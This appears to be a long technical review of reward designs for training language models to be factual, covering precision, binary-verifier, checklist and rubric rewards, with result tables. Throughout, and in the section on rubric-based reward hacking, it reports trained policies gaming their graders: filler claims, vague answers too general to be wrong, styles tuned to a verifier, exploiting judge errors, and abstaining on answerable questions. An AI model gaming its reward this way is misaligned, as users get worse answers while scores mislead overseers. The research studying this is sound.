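|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | n/a | n/a | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
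| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

When the reward measured only precision, answers contained more supported facts and half as many unsupported ones, but their win rate as judged by GPT-4o fell. Some of the new facts had little to do with the question. Adding the detail term to the reward produced the highest precision of any run but also the lowest win rate. The model had filled its answers with true but irrelevant general statements, which raised both the precision and detail scores.

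The detail term seems too small to have caused so large a change. Going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds 0.01 × log(39.3/31.0) = 0.0024 to the reward, about the same as raising precision by a quarter of a percentage point. The table has one result per setting, so some of the difference between these two rows may be ordinary variation between training runs.

The relevance term brought the win rate back above 50 per cent and lowered precision by less than two points. How well it protects the win rate depends on λ, the weight on the detail term. At λ = 0.1, going from 29.0 to 44.2 supported claims adds 0.041 to the reward, enough to offset a fall of 41 percentage points in the chance of winning the comparison. The win rate dropped below 50 per cent again with that setting.

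### Where the extra facts came from

In the run that rewarded only precision and relevance, the hallucination rate fell by 23.1 percentage points and the number of supported claims rose by 23 per cent. These headline results also appear in the ICML version by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues.

So the extra detail came without any reward for detail. However, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that F/(T + 1) rises with the number of claims when precision stays the same. Their much shorter training run did not reproduce the gains.

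FACTORY is a test set of human-checked questions that even leading models answered with only about 40 per cent precision. On its hard part, the trained model's precision rose from 22.2 to 54.8 per cent and its supported claims from 7.8 to 20.2. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 22.3 per cent and 10.9 supported claims. The small model could not search while answering, and in training it received only a score for each answer. It probably did not gain more knowledge of these subjects than DeepSeek-V3 has, which suggests that it largely learned to choose safer things to say. FACTORY was also the only test set on which its win rate was below 50 per cent, at 47.1.

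In one of the paper's examples, the models were asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York. The starting model invented a founder and a number of annual emergency visits, and it listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine among the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model left out all of these claims, but it included the uninformative statement that the hospital's many specialties help to make it a comprehensive medical centre.

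Win rates on the other sets ranged from 50.4 per cent on AlpacaFact, whose instructions come from real users, to 65.2 per cent on LongFact. These results support the team's claim that usefulness did not suffer, but they are weaker evidence that it improved, particularly on the questions that most resemble real use.

The team also trained a model with DPO on pairs of answers that differed in precision but had similar lengths. Its precision of 67.8 per cent was almost as high as the headline model's, but its win rate was 37.8 per cent, 17 points lower. GRPO with precision alone had a win rate of 43.5 per cent, so training on newly sampled answers accounts for roughly 6 of those points and the relevance term, which DPO also lacked, for the other 11.

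No person checked any of these answers. The team names this as a limitation and cites an estimate that human fact-checking costs $4 per answer.

### One point for an answer without contradictions

Chen, Asai and colleagues wanted a reward that would reduce errors without making the model worse at anything else. They took questions with checkable answers from real chatbot conversations, searched the web once for each question, and stored up to ten pages. During training, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model acted as the verifier, reading the policy's answer alongside eight passages from those pages. It was instructed not to count omissions as errors.

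The table compares this reward with others for Qwen3-8B. Errors in long answers are the share of unsupported claims, averaged over biographies and a set of questions about real-world entities. Errors in short answers are the share of questions answered wrongly, averaged over PopQA and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. GPT-4.1 judged the AlpacaEval answers, and the score corrects for answer length.

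| Training | Errors, long answers | Errors, short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Imitation of well-supported answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| General LLM judge as reward | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore as reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

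Training on the general judge's scores made long answers less accurate and barely changed the AlpacaEval score. In one of the paper's examples, correcting a factual error in an answer raised the judge's score by only 0.1, so a policy trained on such scores gains little reward for getting facts right.

The VeriScore reward removed nearly as many errors from long answers as the binary one, but it lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points. The team describes the resulting answers as superficial, with statements too general to be wrong. The binary reward's lead on long answers comes almost entirely from the biographies, where 45.8 per cent of claims were unsupported under the binary reward and 51.7 per cent under VeriScore. On the other set, the rates were 29.2 and 29.5 per cent. The difference was larger for the smaller Qwen3-4B, whose long answers had error rates of 37.7 per cent under the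 binary reward and 46.9 per cent under VeriScore.

This comparison does not show which of the two ICML designs is better, because the VeriScore reward here had no relevance term. The ablations by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues suggest that leaving out this term reduces usefulness, and that adding it could have prevented much of the loss. The VeriScore run also stopped after 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000, to limit its effect on the usefulness tests.

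The ICML abstract reports relative reductions of 39.3 per cent for long answers and 54.4 per cent for short ones. These match the table apart from rounding, so publication did not change the main results.

### What the policy stopped saying

In the biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Wrong claims therefore fell from 21.2 to 5.0. An answer less than half as long with almost as much true information is an improvement for nearly any reader. Answers to general instructions also became shorter, and the judge scored them about the same as before, even without the correction for length (59.4 before training and 59.3 after).

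On short questions the policy learned to abstain, which it did on 55.2 per cent of PopQA questions and 27.5 per cent of GPQA questions. Some of the answers it withheld would have been right. The number of correct answers can be worked out from the error rates and the accuracy on attempted questions:

| Per 1,000 questions | Wrong before | Wrong after | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
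| PopQA | 712 | 268 | 204 | 180 |
| GPQA | 500 | 283 | 488 | 441 |

For each correct answer it gave up, the policy avoided about 18 errors on PopQA and between four and five on GPQA. Giving up those correct answers is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about a twentieth of the benefit from a right one on PopQA, or about a fifth on GPQA.

When instructed to answer every question, the policy was slightly more accurate after training than before on both tests (up from 20.2 to 20.6 per cent on PopQA and from 48.2 to 48.8 per cent on GPQA), so training had not reduced its ability to answer correctly.

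The same reward can also produce useless answers. Under the weaker KL penalty, β = 0.001, one smaller model wrote brief, empty replies, which lowered its AlpacaEval score. The main 8-billion-parameter run used the same value without trouble, so the failure is probably specific to the smaller model, and developers have to find a suitable penalty for each model by trial.

### Which part of the binary reward does the work

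The binary reward differs from VeriScore in what the checker reads, what it tests for and how it scores. Chen, Asai's team tried several combinations:

| Reward | Checker reads | Test | Score | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | whole answer | contradiction | 0 or 1 | about the same |
| Rated version | whole answer | contradiction | 0 to 10 | worse |
| VeriScore | claims | support | graded | worse |
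| VeriScore with a cut-off | claims | support | 1 from 0.5 upwards | worse |
| Conflict-only VeriScore | claims | contradiction | graded | worse |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison because they share a verifier and the passages. The policy trained on ratings learned to write in styles that the verifier rated higher. GRPO makes this easy because it can turn a small difference in ratings into a large advantage. Suppose all eight answers to a question are free of errors, and the verifier rates seven of them 9 and the other 10 because it sounds more assured. The mean is 9.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the assured answer gets an advantage of +2.65 for its tone. With scores of 0 and 1, all eight answers tie and the policy learns nothing from the question, which is the right outcome.

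Using a 0-or-1 score was not enough, since VeriScore with a cut-off still made answers less useful. But a cut-off at 0.5 is much looser than requiring no errors, because an answer with several false claims can pass. Checking only for contradictions was not enough either. With this check, a failed search does no harm, because if all the passages are irrelevant, every answer passes and the scores tie. A test for support would instead mark down true claims. Yet the policy trained on the share of uncontradicted claims still drifted towards correct but barely relevant statements, because each one raised the share.

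The team concludes that reading the whole answer and scoring it 0 or 1 are both necessary. The experiments support the need for 0-or-1 scoring with this verifier, but they do not isolate the effect of reading the whole answer, because no run checked claims one at a time for contradictions and then gave 1 only if every claim passed. With perfect checkers, that reward would be identical to the binary one, so a difference between them would show how much seeing the claims in context helps or hurts the verifier.

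### All or nothing, with a stricter test

A third team, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), tried something close to the missing run in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. They gave a long answer 1 point only if reference documents supported all its claims, rather than merely not contradicting them. They deducted up to 0.2 points if the answer was thin and 0.2 if it was garbled or repetitive. They used no KL penalty.

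The table shows Qwen3-4B before and after training. FACTS Grounding supplies a document with each question, while the other two tests rely on the model's memory. The last two columns show the average number of claims multiplied by the share that were correct or incorrect.

| Test | Fully correct answers | Correct claims per answer | Incorrect claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | 47.1% → 79.4% | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
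| FActScore biographies | 5.0% → 44.2% | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| LongFact | 38.0% → 73.0% | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |

On the biographies, where most of the model's claims had been wrong, training removed errors and added some correct claims. On the other two tests, where most of its claims had been right, training removed about three correct claims for each error. This loss is expected, because an all-or-nothing reward favours short answers.

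The share of fully correct biographies is also inflated, because an answer without claims counts as fully correct. The trained model refused about 30 per cent of these questions, so only about 14 of the 44 percentage points can come from actual biographies without errors.

Scoring answers 0 or 1 made little difference in this setting. When the team used the share of supported claims as the reward in a separate run, the share of correct claims was slightly higher and the number of fully correct answers was about the same. Together with the shrinking answers, this suggests that a binary score does not by itself protect useful detail. The binary reward used by Chen, Asai and colleagues may have preserved more detail because unsupported details can pass a test for contradictions, or because of the KL penalty. The two experiments also used different models, questions and checkers, so comparing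 them can't separate these explanations.

Wang and colleagues tried two ways to restore the detail. The first replaced the penalty for answers with too little detail with a bonus whenever a judge found the new answer more informative than the starting model's. This did not raise the number of claims. The researchers suspect that the judge kept choosing the shorter answers because the starting model's long ones contained so many errors. The second rewarded the number of claims relative to the starting model's answer. This made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy of the methods on all three tests.

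For short questions, the same project gave 1 point for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected score than refusing whenever the chance of being right exceeds 10 per cent. The results fit this threshold fairly well. Before training, Qwen3-4B attempted 73 per cent of the questions in SimpleQA and got 4 per cent of those right. After training, it attempted 15 per cent and got 12 per cent of those right. On the easier TriviaQA, whose training questions the team had used, wrong answers fell from 65.9 to 28.9 per cent and right answers rose from 33.7 to 45.4 per cent.

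The policy's refusals depended on its instructions. In another run, only half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the team tested the model without that instruction, it refused none of the unanswerable questions. Anyone who relies on trained abstention would benefit from keeping the instruction in the prompt.

### The two ICML rewards in another team's hands

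*Only Say What You Know* compares its own method with versions of both ICML rewards. It trained four models on each reward, using VeriScore without the relevance term, and measured F1@K on five sets of long-answer questions. For each model, the average scores with the two rewards were within 0.7 points of each other. Neither reward improved Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B by more than 0.2 points, while each added one or two points on Qwen3-14B and about 6.5 on Llama-3.1-8B.

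The small gains on Qwen3-8B are surprising given the original biography results. For an answer with F supported claims out of T, where F is at most K, F1@K simplifies to 2F/(T + K). Going from 8.8 supported claims out of 30.0 to 8.6 out of 13.6 should raise the score from about 0.44 to 0.73 at K = 10, and from 0.29 to 0.39 even at K = 30. In the retraining, Qwen3-8B's biography score rose only from 39.9 to 40.1 per cent.

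Averages only approximate the scores of individual answers, and the two projects used different claim checkers. The second team also had less reason to tune a rival's reward. Even so, using a binary reward does not seem to guarantee the large reduction in wrong claims.

The paper's own method did better than both rewards on all four models. VeriScore checks each step of the model's reasoning, and GPT-5 rewrites the answer to remove or soften whatever came from unreliable steps. The model then learns to imitate the result, including the reliability labels. On Qwen3-8B, this method's F1@K was 69.1 per cent, against 65.2 and 65.8 for the two rewards. F1@K does not measure relevance, so the comparison does not show which answers readers would prefer.

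### Rewarding what the model already knows

Training can also work without searches if most of the checking happens beforehand. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called KLCF, based on the idea that a model's answers should contain as much as possible of what it has reliably learned, and nothing else.

To find out what that is, the team has the starting model answer each question eight times and checks all the claims against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and trivia, become a checklist of about 11 facts per question. Supported and refuted claims also serve to train a second model, which estimates from its own memory whether a claim is true. During policy training, three scores then need no search:

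- coverage: the share of the checklist that the answer states correctly
- checklist precision: the share of the listed facts it addresses that it gets right
- truthfulness: the second model's average estimate over all claims in the answer

The main run gave a weight of 0.25 to coverage of the listed facts, 0.25 to accuracy on the listed facts that the answer addresses, and 0.5 to the average truthfulness of its claims. If an answer gets 6 of 11 listed facts right, gets one wrong and omits four, and its claims average 0.90 for truthfulness, it earns 0.25 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.80. An answer that states a single listed fact, with a truthfulness of 0.99, earns 0.77. The short answer scores higher on accuracy and truthfulness, so the longer one earns more only because of its coverage. A preference reward model adds up to about 0.1 for general quality, and a length penalty discourages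 very long answers.

The ablations show the same pattern as the three-part reward. With truthfulness alone as the reward, Qwen2.5-14B reached its highest precision on LongFact, 79.3 per cent, but its win rate against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4.1, was only 36.8 per cent. With the two checklist scores alone, the win rate was 95.0 per cent and precision was 67.2 per cent, slightly below the starting model's 68.5. The main run had 70.4 per cent precision and a win rate of 94.6 per cent.

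Such win rates are weak evidence of usefulness, because the starting model here had no training as an assistant and worked from ten examples in its prompt, and GPT-4.1 was instructed to rank answers by factuality and comprehensiveness. A comparison that started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 is more informative. FActScore, the reward in the second and third rows, is an older claim checker that measures precision.

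| Reward | Supported claims as a share of 64 | Precision | F1@64 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.403 | 76.0% | 0.507 | n/a |
| FActScore | 0.406 | 78.0% | 0.504 | 29.6% |
| FActScore and number of claims | 0.652 | 75.7% | 0.685 | 70.3% |
| KLCF | 0.668 | 78.3% | 0.692 | 79.3% |

Adding the number of claims to the FActScore reward closed nearly all of the gap with KLCF in F1@64 and most of the gap in win rate. On the hard FACTORY questions, that combination had a slightly higher F1@64 than KLCF (0.247 against 0.242). Much of KLCF's advantage over a precision reward seems to come from rewarding quantity in some form, with a smaller contribution from the checklist.

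Unlike a plain count of claims, the checklist ties that quantity to the question. But it contains only what the starting model happened to get right in eight attempts, whereas a rubric lists what an answer should include. If the model never mentions the bridge at Hale, rewarding coverage will not teach it to. Li and colleagues accept this limit because they want the model to express what it already knows rather than learn new facts.

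The truthfulness model is also less reliable than its test score suggests. It classified 83 per cent of claims correctly in a test with equal numbers of true and false claims. In the team's data for this model size, Wikipedia refuted fewer than 5 per cent of the claims it could settle. If the truthfulness model is equally accurate on true and false claims, about four in five of the claims it classifies as false are true. The reward uses the model's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, which reduces the effect, but obscure true facts probably still lower the policy's reward.

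### What checking costs

Claim-by-claim checking during training needs a lot of hardware. To check an answer in under five seconds, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues needed eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter model running on 32 H100 graphics processors. Another 40 processors trained the policy and generated its answers.

Each training step with the binary reward scores 128 answers using 128 verifier calls and no searches, because the pages are already stored. At the rates Rajendhran and colleagues measured for VeriScore, scoring the same answers would take about 4,700 model calls and 2,900 searches. But the stored pages come from a search for the question, so they are less likely to cover a side remark in the answer than the pages VeriScore finds by searching for each claim separately.

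KLCF's reward took 2.0 seconds per answer to compute, compared with 10.6 for the claim checker FActScore and 10.9 for another, VeriScore. All three used models of the same size and ran many checks in parallel. During training, scoring took 127 seconds per step with KLCF's reward and 1,056 with FActScore. Including generation and the update, a step took 212 seconds instead of 1,141.

The preparation took about 20 hours, and faster training makes up that time after 78 steps. Preparation used only 4 processors, while training used 16, so the processor time is recovered after about 20 steps. The team describes the checklists and reward models as reusable across model sizes, but its experiments used separate ones for the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Separate ones fit the method better, since a larger model has knowledge that a smaller model's checklist would leave out.

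## Training on coverage of what the question asks for

Rewarding checked facts tends to shorten answers, but rewarding length or the number of true claims encourages filler. A judge who compares whole answers may pick the better one, but that choice alone doesn't show what the other left out.

After their all-or-nothing reward removed three correct claims for each error on two tests, Wang and colleagues turned to a rubric for each question. *From Refuse to Richness* uses these rubrics both to train policies and to test them.

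### How two models write a rubric

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each write a checklist for the question, using the supplied document if there is one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b then merges the two checklists, removes duplicates and keeps at most 25 points. Each point has a label, a description and, where possible, the evidence for it. A point is required if either GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 Flash marked it as required. The team chose these two models after a trial with 75 questions, in which their checklists covered what a varied set of models put in their answers.

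Merging protects against omissions, but it also keeps any poor point that either model proposed. *ConRub-Med* (2026) gives an idea of how common such points are. Two experts judged 86 to 87 per cent of the criteria in medical rubrics from a single generator to be clinically relevant, compared with 99.3 per cent in rubrics built by the paper's consensus procedure.

### One answer through the reward

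An answer scores up to 0.8 for covering the required points and, if it covers all of them, up to 0.2 more for covering optional ones. If a rubric has no optional points, an answer can score at most 0.8.

Suppose the ferry rubric requires the date of the last sailing and the other way across. Its optional points are the distance to Hale and the date the ferry returns in spring. Answer C gives the right date for the last sailing, the bridge and the distance, but also mentions a free car park that doesn't exist. It covers both required points and one of the two optional points, so its coverage is 0.8 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.9.

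The combined reward is

reward = 0.5 × grounding + 0.4 × coverage + 0.1 × relevance

Grounding is 1 if the judge finds support for every factual sentence, and 0 otherwise. Relevance is 1 if a judge prefers the answer over one the untrained model wrote earlier. Suppose the supplied page is up to date but doesn't mention a car park, and the relevance judge prefers answer C. The reward is then 0 + 0.36 + 0.1 = 0.46.

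| Answer | Grounding | Coverage | Relevance (assumed) | Combined reward | Grounding × coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right and complete) | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.9 |
| C (invented car park) | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.46 | 0 |
| D (right, half the question) | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.4 |
| E (true, beside the point) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

One invented detail lowers C's score more than leaving out half the answer lowers D's. C even scores slightly below E, which doesn't help the traveller at all.

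The last column shows an all-or-nothing alternative, in which coverage counts only if the whole answer is supported. The two rules differ most after an answer has gone wrong. Suppose an answer covers four of eight required points, and the policy considers adding a fifth that it will get right with probability q. If everything so far is supported, the sum makes this worthwhile when

q × 0.32/8 > (1 − q) × 0.5, that is, when q is above 93 per cent

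Leaving relevance aside, the product sets a lower threshold than the sum, at 80 per cent. But once an answer contains an unsupported sentence, the sum makes any further attempt worthwhile, while the product stays at zero whatever the policy adds. If all the sampled answers contain an unsupported sentence, their products are all zero and GRPO has no training signal, whereas the sum still gives higher rewards to those with better coverage.

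Rewarding coverage does not protect against a bad source, because a rubric written from the old timetable would presumably require the answer to give 15 November as the closing date.

### Five rewards compared

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They trained each model with five different rewards and kept everything else the same. Half of the 4,000 training prompts came with documents, and the other half were real chatbot prompts without any. Four of the rewards were grounding alone, rubric coverage alone, the combined reward, and an equal mix of grounding and coverage. The fifth, adapted from the three-part reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, was grounding plus small bonuses for supported sentences and for relevance.

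In early runs with grounding alone, the DeepSeek model's answers shrank within a few steps, so the team gave very short answers a fixed penalty.

The first three columns of results are averages over four tests of 256 questions each: FACTS Grounding, LongFact, and biographies with and without the person's Wikipedia page. Gemini 3 Flash and gpt-oss-120b graded the answers. The last two columns show results on tests unlike the training task.

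| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Factual sentences | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** | | | | | |
| None | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.126 | 0.208 |
| Grounding | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Grounding, general bonuses | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.131 | 0.206 |
| Grounding, rubric | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.135 | 0.180 |
| Grounding, rubric, relevance | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
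| Rubric | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.159 | 0.376 |
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B** | | | | | |
| None | 0.206 | 0.364 | 19.4 | 0.064 | 0.046 |
| Grounding | 0.496 | 0.223 | 8.9 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| Grounding, general bonuses | 0.512 | 0.163 | 8.6 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Grounding, rubric | 0.499 | 0.457 | 17.3 | 0.075 | 0.028 |
| Grounding, rubric, relevance | 0.382 | 0.461 | 17.8 | 0.095 | 0.058 |
| Rubric | 0.149 | 0.528 | 34.5 | 0.092 | 0.056 |

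(The paper's summary appears to swap the labels of the DeepSeek model's two rewards without a rubric; the table follows its results for each test. Those results also give the combined reward 0.451 for full support and 0.436 for coverage, instead of 0.382 and 0.461.)

The grounding reward alone made both models' answers better supported but less complete, and the rubric reward alone did the opposite. The combined reward improved both measures in both models. Qwen's gain of 6 points in fully supported answers has a sampling error of roughly 4 points either way.

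The trade-off between support and coverage seems to vary by model. Adding the rubric to grounding removed most of Qwen's gain in supported answers, but it doubled the DeepSeek model's coverage without reducing its support.

### What the averages hide

The biographies written without documents distort the Qwen averages. On this test, the untrained model covered about 39 per cent of the rubric. After training, it covered only about 4 per cent with every reward, even when only coverage was rewarded. The rewards don't easily explain such a uniform drop, and the team may have scored the untrained model under different conditions. The share of fully supported answers was also almost zero after training, which the paper attributes to the model's lack of knowledge about the people.

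Without this test, the Qwen averages are:

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.252 | 0.483 |
| Grounding | 0.548 | 0.433 |
| Grounding, general bonuses | 0.409 | 0.545 |
| Grounding, rubric, relevance | 0.364 | 0.653 |
| Rubric | 0.129 | 0.712 |

Grounding alone now lowers coverage by 5 points instead of 12.5, and the combined reward raises it by 17 instead of 4. Coverage also rises with the general bonuses instead of falling, so the evidence against them comes mainly from the DeepSeek model, whose coverage fell by more than half. That model also provides the clearest evidence that grounding alone reduces coverage, since both graders recorded lower coverage on each of the other three tests.

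Counting fully supported answers also makes long answers look unreliable, because one unsupported sentence is enough to fail an answer. On FACTS Grounding, Gemini judged 85.5 per cent of Qwen's answers fully supported after training on grounding alone, with 4.6 factual sentences per answer. With the combined reward, the figure was 60.8 per cent, with 15.5 sentences per answer. If sentences fail independently, both results correspond to about 97 per cent of sentences being supported, compared with 92 per cent before training. By the same calculation, the policy trained only on rubrics has 96 per cent of its sentences supported, although only 27.1 per cent of its answers were fully supported. These estimates are rough because errors cluster. On biographies written with the Wikipedia page, the rubric-only policy also does slightly worse per sentence than the untrained model. Still, much of the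 apparent loss of grounding comes from writing more sentences.

### Harm outside the training task

CL-bench gives a model a short context and scores its work against a checklist for each task. For creative writing, GPT-4.1 compares the model's text with text from a fixed baseline. Training on grounding alone lowered both scores in both models. Qwen's writing score fell by half, and the DeepSeek model's CL-bench score fell by more than half.

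A story has no source to support its sentences, so a policy that has learned to avoid unsupported statements would probably write poor fiction. The harm to performance on CL-bench is more worrying, because those tasks also require the model to use supplied material.

Only the combined reward beat the untrained model on supported answers and both outside tests for both models. Some of those gains are tiny, such as the rise from 0.126 to 0.136 on CL-bench, and the paper doesn't report repeated training runs. The relevance term may account for much of the gain in writing. Adding it raised Qwen's writing score from 0.180 to 0.292, and its judge was told to consider helpfulness, completeness and structure but not to focus on factuality. Wang and colleagues also report that multiplying coverage by grounding did badly on the outside tests, but give no figures.

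The gains in coverage are partly circular, because Gemini 3 Flash helped write the rubrics and also graded the answers, while gpt-oss-120b both merged the rubrics and graded the answers. A policy could therefore score well by learning what these models tend to include in rubrics, whether or not readers want it. CL-bench is a more independent test because it has its own checklists. Both policies were small, so larger models might not show the same trade-offs.

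### Checklists from several web pages

*Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, ACL 2026) introduces RioRAG, which builds the checklist from search results. For each of 10,000 everyday questions, RioRAG retrieves web pages, extracts short facts called nuggets from each page, and merges them into one checklist. The policy answers with these pages in its context, and its reward is the share of the checklist that the answer covers. The reward shrinks exponentially once the answer exceeds a set length.

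The formulas only group the facts and remove duplicates, although the paper describes these steps as cross-source checks. A fact found on one page counts as much as a fact found on five. If the old timetable were among the pages, its closing date could be listed alongside the correct one.

The table shows the average share of reference facts that answers contained on LongFact.

| Method | Fact recall |
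|---|---|
| Prompting with the pages, no training | 49.6% |
| DPO | 62.8% |
| RioRAG | 72.8% |
| RioRAG without the length penalty | 56.2% |
| Checklist written from the full pages, without extracting facts first | 37.0% |
| Scores from a 32-billion-parameter generative reward model | 54.7% |

In the last row's direct comparison on factual questions, the checklist beat a general reward model by 18 points. This advantage depends heavily on how the checklist is made, since making it without extracting facts from each page gave worse results than no training. Wang, Ren and colleagues also found that without the length penalty, answers became very long while the reward hardly changed.

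RioRAG's reward has no grounding term, but its hallucination rate on the RAGChecker test set was 20.9 per cent, compared with 37.0 per cent for prompting alone. This looks very different from the collapse in supported answers with Qwen's rubric-only reward. The length penalty probably helped, and the policy always had documents to work from. RAGChecker also doesn't fail a whole answer for a single unsupported sentence.

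### Rubrics for medical answers

Much of the work on rubric rewards is in medicine, partly because of HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write the training rubrics from reference answers. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. Its essential criteria are the correct formula and a recommendation of about 150 mEq over the first four hours. A criterion with less weight is an explanation of why the doctor should correct only part of the deficit at first.

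They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer raised the HealthBench score by nearly 8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric raised it by 4 more. Model-written rubrics did about as well as human-written ones. But HealthBench also grades answers against rubrics, so its scores may not reflect faults that rubrics tend to leave out.

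Two studies compare checklists with standard reward models more directly, though mostly on following instructions. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), DPO with checklist scores raised the share of FollowBench tasks on which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met every constraint from 71.4 to 75.3 per cent. DPO on preference pairs chosen with the reward model Skywork-27B lowered it to 69.5 per cent. Skywork did better on AlpacaEval, with a length-corrected score of 41.5 against 37.1 for the checklist.

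Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRubrics*, trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to write and apply rubrics. The trained judge scored 82.2 per cent at spotting off-topic answers, compared with 44.0 per cent for the same model when it was only prompted to use rubrics this way. On the RM-Bench chat questions with planted factual errors, training raised the score only from 63.9 to 65.7 per cent.

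### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) asked whether answers that score better on a rubric are better overall. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific rubrics and had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the results. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the policy increasingly exploited the judge's mistakes. By the end of training, the panel unanimously rejected 65 per cent of the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited, up from 39 per cent early on. With gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, this share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

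The problem persisted with the better judge. On the medical questions, the panel preferred the trained policy's answer 85.8 per cent of the time when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer 78.4 per cent of the time without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

The likely reason is that about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while under 9 per cent went to criteria that required the judge to verify a statement or check that something was absent. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should mention, but not every false thing it might say. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this explanation as correlational, and they ran training only once in each setting.

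### What should be added to what

Adding up separate criteria can also reward an answer more for naming relevant items than for giving the most important advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and recorded how a weighted sum of criteria changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", a policy trained on such a sum replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

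The experiments trained Qwen3-4B on the same prompts but varied how the criteria were turned into a reward. Coverage here is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that clinicians wrote and the training never used.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
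| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, credit only if all in a group hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that cancels its credit | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |

Answers that were 42 per cent shorter were hardly more appropriate, so length alone doesn't explain the damage. The better rewards all avoid scoring each criterion separately and adding up the results. Partial credit for each group worked as well as strict all-or-nothing credit. None of these rewards restored appropriateness to its starting level, though the untrained model scored well partly by giving cautious answers that met few of the detailed requirements.

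Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that criteria with equal weights can still have unequal influence, because influence also depends on how decisively the judge scores each criterion. If meeting one criterion raises the judge's score from 0.1 to 0.9 and meeting another raises it from 0.4 to 0.6, the first counts four times as much at equal weight. Correcting for these differences with the true labels made rankings worse, partly because it magnified the noise in the judge's less decisive scores. Limiting how much any one criterion could contribute worked better.

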